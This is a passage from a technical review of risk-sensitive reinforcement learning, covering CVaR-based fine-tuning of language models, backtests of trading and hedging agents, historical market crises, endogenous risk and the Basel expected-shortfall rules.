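The advantage shrank under extreme changes. The study suggests that the diffusion model generates difficult trajectories that are still plausible under the training physics, so it rarely produces any that resemble a robot's experience under very different gravity. CVaR worked less well as a constraint on PPO. The constrained agent scored below ordinary PPO on two of the three walking and running tasks, even in the training environment.

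### Language models

Many developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores each response, and the language model learns to produce higher-scoring responses. Here, an action is the next word or word fragment, and an episode is one response. Standard RLHF maximises the average score, so many good responses can offset a rare, very harmful one.

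In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue film reviews positively, and GPT-2 to continue online comments without toxic language. To counter blindness to success, they began training with all responses and gradually dropped the best-scoring ones, as in Greenberg and colleagues' remedy. For the same reason, they started from a model that had already learned from positive or non-toxic text.

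The table gives the average score on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better.

| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Other toxic prompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvements on toxic language are large compared with the differences between training runs. For GPT-2's film reviews, the scores varied more between runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. GPT-J had only one run. The risk-averse GPT-2 also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. These scores measure typical responses to difficult prompts, so they don't show how often an ordinary prompt leads to a terrible response.

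In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure that risk by calculating CVaR over different responses to the same prompt. They also make the tail share an input, so a user can change it without retraining. A small network converts the chosen share into a mixture of five sets of extra weights, which add about 1% to the size of the model. They trained at tail shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at shares in between. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

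| Model | Safety, CVaR at 0.2 | Safety, CVaR at 0.8 | Film reviews, CVaR at 0.2 | Film reviews, CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Trained separately for each test share | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The adjustable model nearly matched separate models at tail shares it had not trained on. On safety, though, the model trained only at 0.1 did almost as well at both shares, so a developer could choose the strictest setting and lose little. The safety score measures only harm, so a model could become evasive or unhelpful without scoring worse. On film reviews, where the score measures success at the task, the strict model lost more of its broader performance.

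Liu and colleagues also had a different language model, Gemma 4, judge the responses. The adjustable model still did about as well as the separately trained ones, so its results don't depend entirely on the reward model used to train it.

Neither study's main experiments test prompts unlike those used in training. The closest case is the Wikipedia task, in which toxic comments made up 30% of the training data and 50% of the test data. This shift is mild, and Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare results under the two mixtures. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error at new tail shares, but it assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same. If a user invents a new way to provoke harmful text, CVaR training will have given such prompts no extra weight at any tail share. The model might still respond cautiously to them, just as the vehicle kept its margin when the obstacles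 moved, but these experiments cannot show whether it would.

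## Observation: historical prices and market crises

A backtest runs a trained agent through recorded prices, ideally from a later period than the training data. The crashes and recoveries in those prices are real, whereas a simulated market contains only the events that someone programmed into it. However, there is only one history to run.

### What a backtest can show

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained an agent to hedge a dealer's S&P 500 options on data from 1996 to 2017. They tested it on 40-day windows between January 2018 and August 2023, starting on 1,386 different days. These windows overlap heavily, and only about 35 non-overlapping ones fit in the period. The worst 5% of those 35 is fewer than two windows, so the agent's CVaR at tail share 0.05 depends on very few separate market events.

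The agent's CVaR was −77.7, against −80.2 for the standard hedging rule, which is a 3.1% smaller tail loss. When Chen and colleagues resampled the start dates, the 95% interval for this 2.5-point gain was 1.1 to 3.8. When they resampled whole blocks of 63 trading days, which allows for the overlap, it was −2.1 to 8.1, so the gain could be due to chance. All five training runs beat the rule, but they all faced the same five and a half years, so they don't show how much the result would vary under a different market history.

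Hindsight adds a further bias. If a researcher tries 20 worthless strategies on one year of prices, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1, so the best of the 20 will average about 1.9. Even a researcher who tests only one strategy chooses the data already knowing which markets did well.

*Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (Gelissen and Yuan, 2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.31 over 22 months for an agent that invests in US and Chinese shares and gold. If monthly returns are independent and roughly normal, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.9. The interval does not account for the choice of assets, and the price of gold rose steeply in 2025.

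### How five tests treated risk

The other three tests cover gas, currencies and shares:

- Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, traded contracts on the main European gas market.
- Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a fixed record of trades in currencies and stock funds.
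- Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, gave a share-trading agent scores that a language model had extracted from the news.

| Study | Reward at each step | Risk aversion | Training and test periods | Runs and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Change in the value of the hedged portfolio, after costs | CVaR of the predicted return, tail share 0.05 | 1996–2017, then 2018–2023 | Five runs; the wider interval includes zero |
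| Gelissen and Yuan | Gain in a concave utility, minus 0.05 times the CVaR of next month's loss | In the reward | Data from December 2013; last 24 monthly decisions held out, from July 2024 | Ten policies averaged into one portfolio |
| Hêche and colleagues | Position times price change, divided by recent volatility | CVaR of the predicted return, tail shares 0.1 to 0.9 | Four pairs of periods within 2017–2022, with 90-day tests | One result per test, no intervals |
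| Yoo and Woo | Profit relative to the starting balance | Worst plausible CVaR, or a similar measure | February to December 2023, with no split by date described | Five runs, with the spread across runs |
| Yang | Change in account value, the standard reward of the toolkit | None described | 2023–2024, then each half of 2025 | Five runs, with the spread across runs |

Only Gelissen and Yuan put a risk penalty into the reward, and it was mild. Cutting the CVaR of next month's loss from 8% to 6% of the portfolio raises the reward by 0.001, about as much as an extra return of 0.1% that month. Their main comparisons vary the training data, the inputs and the method of combining policies, but none removes the penalty, so the high Sharpe ratio is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

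### A hedge that was partly a bet

An option's delta is the change in its value when the index moves by one unit. Under the standard rule, delta hedging, the dealer holds just enough of the index to cancel the total delta of its options. Chen and colleagues' agent observed the total delta and the level of the index, and chose what fraction of the delta to cancel. It cancelled about 95% on average, and the remaining exposure usually gained value when the index fell.

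| Market during the 40 days | CVaR, agent | CVaR, delta hedging | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −184.0 | −201.9 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calm and falling | −64.6 | −67.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Calm and rising | −54.7 | −50.9 | 7.4% larger |
| Volatile and rising | −134.6 | −122.5 | 9.9% larger |

The agent had in effect bought insurance against a falling market, at an average cost of 0.65 per window. Its overall tail losses shrank because the largest losses in the test came from falling markets. A much simpler rule, which kept the hedge near 95% of delta and ignored small deviations, achieved about half of the improvement in CVaR and raised average profit by 0.41. A dealer who cares about both CVaR and average profit might well prefer the simpler rule.

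The training data had a large effect on tail loss. Chen and colleagues trained the same algorithm, with the same CVaR objective, on a simulated market with constant volatility and no crashes, and its tail loss was 1.0% larger than delta hedging's. When the simulator used the test period's actual volatility, the tail loss equalled delta hedging's. Training on a simulator with random volatility reduced tail loss by 1.1% relative to delta hedging, and training on recorded prices reduced it by 3.3% over the same number of runs. This fits the theorem that CVaR protects only against a reweighting of the training outcomes. The recorded prices included the 2008 crash, so the 2020 crash differed less from the training data.

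Changing the objective mattered less. An agent trained on VaR at tail share 0.05 improved CVaR by 1.9 points without giving up average profit, compared with a 2.5-point improvement for the agent trained on CVaR. But the comparison included no risk-neutral agent, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from risk aversion and how much from learning on real prices.

### Gas trading and the wrong tail

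Hêche and colleagues compared risk-averse agents with risk-neutral ones, but their reward divides each day's price change by the standard deviation of the last ten changes, including the newest. Suppose the price barely moves for nine days and then falls by 10 euros. The standard deviation is about 3.2 euros, so the reward is about −3.2 per contract. If the price falls by 100 euros instead, the standard deviation is ten times as large and the reward is again about −3.2. An agent that maximises the CVaR of these rewards therefore has little incentive to avoid the larger crash more than the smaller one.

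The table shows the profit of two distributional algorithms in the four tests, all run without trading costs. C51 assigns probabilities to 51 fixed values of the return, while IQN learns the return's quantiles.

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, risk-neutral | 1,308 | 568 | 464 | 325 |
| IQN, tail share 0.5 | 1,143 | 285 | 0 | 0 |
| IQN, tail share 0.1 | 837 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
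| C51, risk-neutral | 1,287 | 51 | 762 | 1,427 |
| C51, tail share 0.1 | 287 | 0 | 755 | −470 |

At tail share 0.1, IQN made exactly zero profit in three tests, presumably because it did not trade. In the first test, however, it held large positions on volatile days more often than the risk-neutral agent, although it was meant to be more cautious. Hêche and colleagues counted how often each agent held at least seven contracts on a volatile day. The count was 86% of the highest possible for this agent and 57% for the risk-neutral one.

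In the fourth test, the most cautious version of C51 lost 470, while the risk-neutral version made 1,427. The cautious version's risk count was only 3%, so the measure did not indicate the loss. The study does not report tail losses in money, which a risk manager would ask for first.

A third algorithm, QR-DQN, earned an average of 873 with a tail share of 0.7 and 681 when risk-neutral. Hêche and colleagues suggest that CVaR's robustness to reweighting may explain such gains. That is possible, but the difference of 192 has a standard error of about 210 across the four tests. By their count, the change of objective also did not make QR-DQN more cautious.

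### Allowing for a wrong estimate

Yoo and Woo try to protect the agent against errors in its estimate of the tail. Five networks each estimate the distribution of returns. The agent maximises the lowest CVaR among all distributions that have a fixed mean and variance and lie within a certain transport distance of the most pessimistic estimate. This distance grows when the five estimates differ more. Since transport moves outcomes to new values, the worst case can include losses absent from the data. But all five networks are trained on the same ten months, so they may all rate a currency as safe because it never crashed in that time.

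They also trained the same agent without the worst-case term, so their comparison isolates that term's effect. Both versions maximised CVaR at tail share 0.5, a mildly cautious objective.

| Market | CVaR without the term | CVaR with it | Mean without the term | Mean with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies, up to 100 times leverage | 454 ± 12 | 557 ± 173 | 2,103 | 2,538 |
| Stock funds, up to 10 times leverage | 30.9 ± 1.2 | 31.2 ± 1.0 | 80.5 | 74.8 |

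In currencies, the gain in CVaR was smaller than the spread across runs. A second risk measure, which counts all outcomes but gives more weight to bad ones, rose more clearly, from 1,308 ± 90 to 1,640 ± 58. For stock funds, the term made almost no difference to CVaR and lowered the mean. Because the data were not split by date, these figures show that the term helped the agent learn from the 2023 record, but they are not evidence that it would help in 2024.

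### The shock of early 2025

Yang's test does separate the training and test periods clearly. The agent trained on data from 2023 and 2024, then traded through the first half of 2025, when new US tariffs shook share prices, and the calmer second half. A language model scored each day's news and company filings for qualities such as sentiment and importance. The table gives Sharpe ratios.

| Agent's inputs | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
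|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 ± 0.62 | 0.81 ± 0.33 |
| Prices and news scores | −0.41 ± 0.69 | 1.00 ± 0.85 |
| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 ± 0.36 | 1.10 ± 0.70 |
| All of these | −0.27 ± 0.28 | 1.04 ± 0.42 |

Nothing beat the price-only agent during the shock, and no difference in that half was statistically significant. Yang concludes that the scores were valid predictors that stopped being useful when conditions changed.

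There is little evidence that the scores were valid, though. In the main measurement, which covers the training years, the two best scores had average rank correlations of only 0.03 and 0.04 with the next five days' returns. Yang chose the wording of the language model's instructions using data from January 2025, and a check on February 2025 gave a slightly negative result. The model also came out in July 2025, so its training data may have included accounts of the 2023 and 2024 events it scored. The scores may have failed in 2025 because they had never predicted returns well.

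During the shock, the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility and one of the economic indicators, closed above 50 in April 2025. It had never exceeded 39 in the training data. A risk penalty might have made the agent hold less beforehand, but there was no penalised version to compare. The hedging tests by He and colleagues on five stocks, which did use a risk measure, remain better evidence about a real shock.

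### Three crises without learning agents

The traders in the next three crises were people using conventional statistical models, not reinforcement-learning agents. The crises show what happened to variances, tail estimates and position sizes when real conditions changed, but not what a trained policy would have done.

Long-Term Capital Management was a US hedge fund that bought bonds it considered cheap and sold similar ones it considered expensive, expecting the price gaps to close. The gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999) reported in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* that the fund held over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of 1998. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps all widened at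 once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, and 14 financial firms put in $3.6 billion in September to prevent a collapse.

Diversification had made the fund's variance look small. Suppose a fund holds 100 equal trades whose profits are uncorrelated. If the correlation between them rises to 0.3, the standard deviation of the total profit grows to 5.5 times its original value, although no single trade has become riskier. So many gaps widening at once was close to a new outcome for a model fitted to the calm years before. CVaR calculated from those years would have missed it too. The fund's size then became a problem, because rivals held the same trades and were also selling them.

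An inventory penalty might have helped, but only if it counted each position separately. The fund's purchases and sales largely offset each other, so a penalty on the net position would have been close to zero.

Traders' own buying and selling caused almost all of the losses of August 2007. Many quantitative funds bought shares that their models ranked highly and sold short those ranked poorly, with little exposure to the market as a whole. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type. It lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.9% on 10 August. At the leverage such funds used, the moves would have been about four times as large. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August.

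Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere, and that others with similar holdings then cut theirs. They had no access to the funds' accounts, but the rapid rebound fits this explanation better than it fits a change in the companies' prospects. Funds that reduced their positions on 9 August to limit risk took permanent losses because they missed the recovery. Earlier share prices would not have revealed the danger, because it depended on how many funds held the same shares.

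March 2020 combined several kinds of change. The S&P 500 fell by 34% in less than five weeks. Falls of about that size had occurred over a few months in 1987 and 2008, so for a model fitted to data that included those years, this was mostly a reweighting of outcomes already in the data, but it was a new outcome for a model fitted only to the years after 2009. Between 9 and 18 March, US government bonds also fell in price as leveraged funds and other investors sold them for cash, which hurt anyone relying on bonds to offset losses on shares.

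The quantitative fund manager Renaissance Technologies told investors that its funds had too little hedging during the collapse and too much during the rebound from April to June, because its models had overcompensated for the first error. A variance estimate that follows recent prices leads to both errors, because it is lowest just before a crisis and highest just after one.

### When everyone has the same limit

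Danielsson and Shin (2003), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish between risks that reach a market from outside and risks that traders create by reacting to one another. They illustrate the second kind with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, and because they all adjusted at the same moment, their steps pushed the bridge further. The bridge would have passed a test in which people walked independently.

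Risk limits can also affect prices. Suppose 50 funds each hold $200 million of shares with a daily volatility of 1%. Each fund must keep the standard deviation of its daily profit at or below $2 million, and updates its variance estimate by giving the latest day a 6% weight.

1. Prices fall by 3.2%. Each fund's holding is now worth $194 million, and its volatility estimate rises to 1.25%. The limit allows only $160 million, so it sells about $33 million.
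2. One fund selling this amount would lower the price by 0.1%. When all 50 sell, they lower it by 5%, and each loses $8 million on the shares it kept.
3. The 5% fall raises the volatility estimate to 1.72%. The limit now allows $116 million, and each fund has to sell another $36 million.

The second loss is larger than the first, and the limits caused it, even though every fund followed a sensible rule. In practice, other investors would eventually buy, but they may wait until prices have fallen much further.

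This puts in doubt Feys's earlier recommendation that a dealer's inventory charge should rise with the variance of the price. In the earlier example of a rising price, the best position is μ/(2φ), so when volatility doubles and φ quadruples, the dealer sells three quarters of its holding. That is good advice for one dealer, but if most dealers follow it, they all sell in the same hour. A fixed φ does not trigger these sales, but it leaves each dealer with more risk than it intended.

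Learned agents could add to the problem if developers train them on the same history with the same objective. All five runs by Chen and colleagues produced agents that tended to buy less of the index than delta hedging requires, especially after prices had fallen. One dealer using such an agent would not affect the market, but if most option dealers used similar agents, a falling market would lose some of its regular buyers. The backtest could not show this effect because recorded prices do not respond to the agent's trades.

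### The Basel response

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, revised its market-risk rules in 2016 and again in 2019. Banks that use their own models had based their capital on VaR at a 99% confidence level, or tail share 0.01. The new rules replace VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is CVaR at tail share 0.025. The two measures are nearly equal for normally distributed losses, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, but they can differ widely when large losses are rare. The lopsided bet described earlier, which usually wins 0.1 but loses 10 about once in a hundred times, has a VaR of +0.1 at the old level and a CVaR of −3.9 at the new one.

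The rules also require a bank to calibrate the measure to a period of stress. The bank looks back at least to 2007 and finds the 12 months that would have been worst for its current positions. Required capital therefore falls less in calm years and jumps less when a crisis begins. In the example of the 50 funds, a limit based on a stressed volatility of 2% would have allowed each fund only $100 million from the start, half of what it could otherwise have held in ordinary times, but the rise in volatility to 1.25% would then have triggered no sales.

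Stress calibration deliberately gives more weight to past crises, so it shares CVaR's main limitation. For example, a bank whose worst year was 2008 prepares for a repeat of 2008. The Committee partly addressed this with a separate stress charge for risks that have too few recorded prices to model. It did less about the risk of crowding, in which many banks choose the same stress year and cut the same positions. The EU and the UK have postponed the new capital requirements, which apply to banks and not to hedge funds.

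### Failures of deployed agents

No regulator or researcher appears to have documented a failure of a deployed trading agent trained by reinforcement learning, with or without a risk penalty. In the best-known automated trading disaster, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $400 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a faulty software installation, and no learned agent was involved.

The nearest case is K1, a system that read news and social media to predict US stock futures and adjusted its strategy as it learned. *Who to Sue When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* (Bloomberg, 2019) reported that K1 lost a Hong Kong investor more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. The investor and the fund manager went to court over what the manager had promised. The public accounts do not show whether K1 used reinforcement learning or what its objective was.

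The lack of documented failures is weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because trading firms seldom disclose which models they use. A fund that loses money does not have to say publicly whether a learned policy made the trades.
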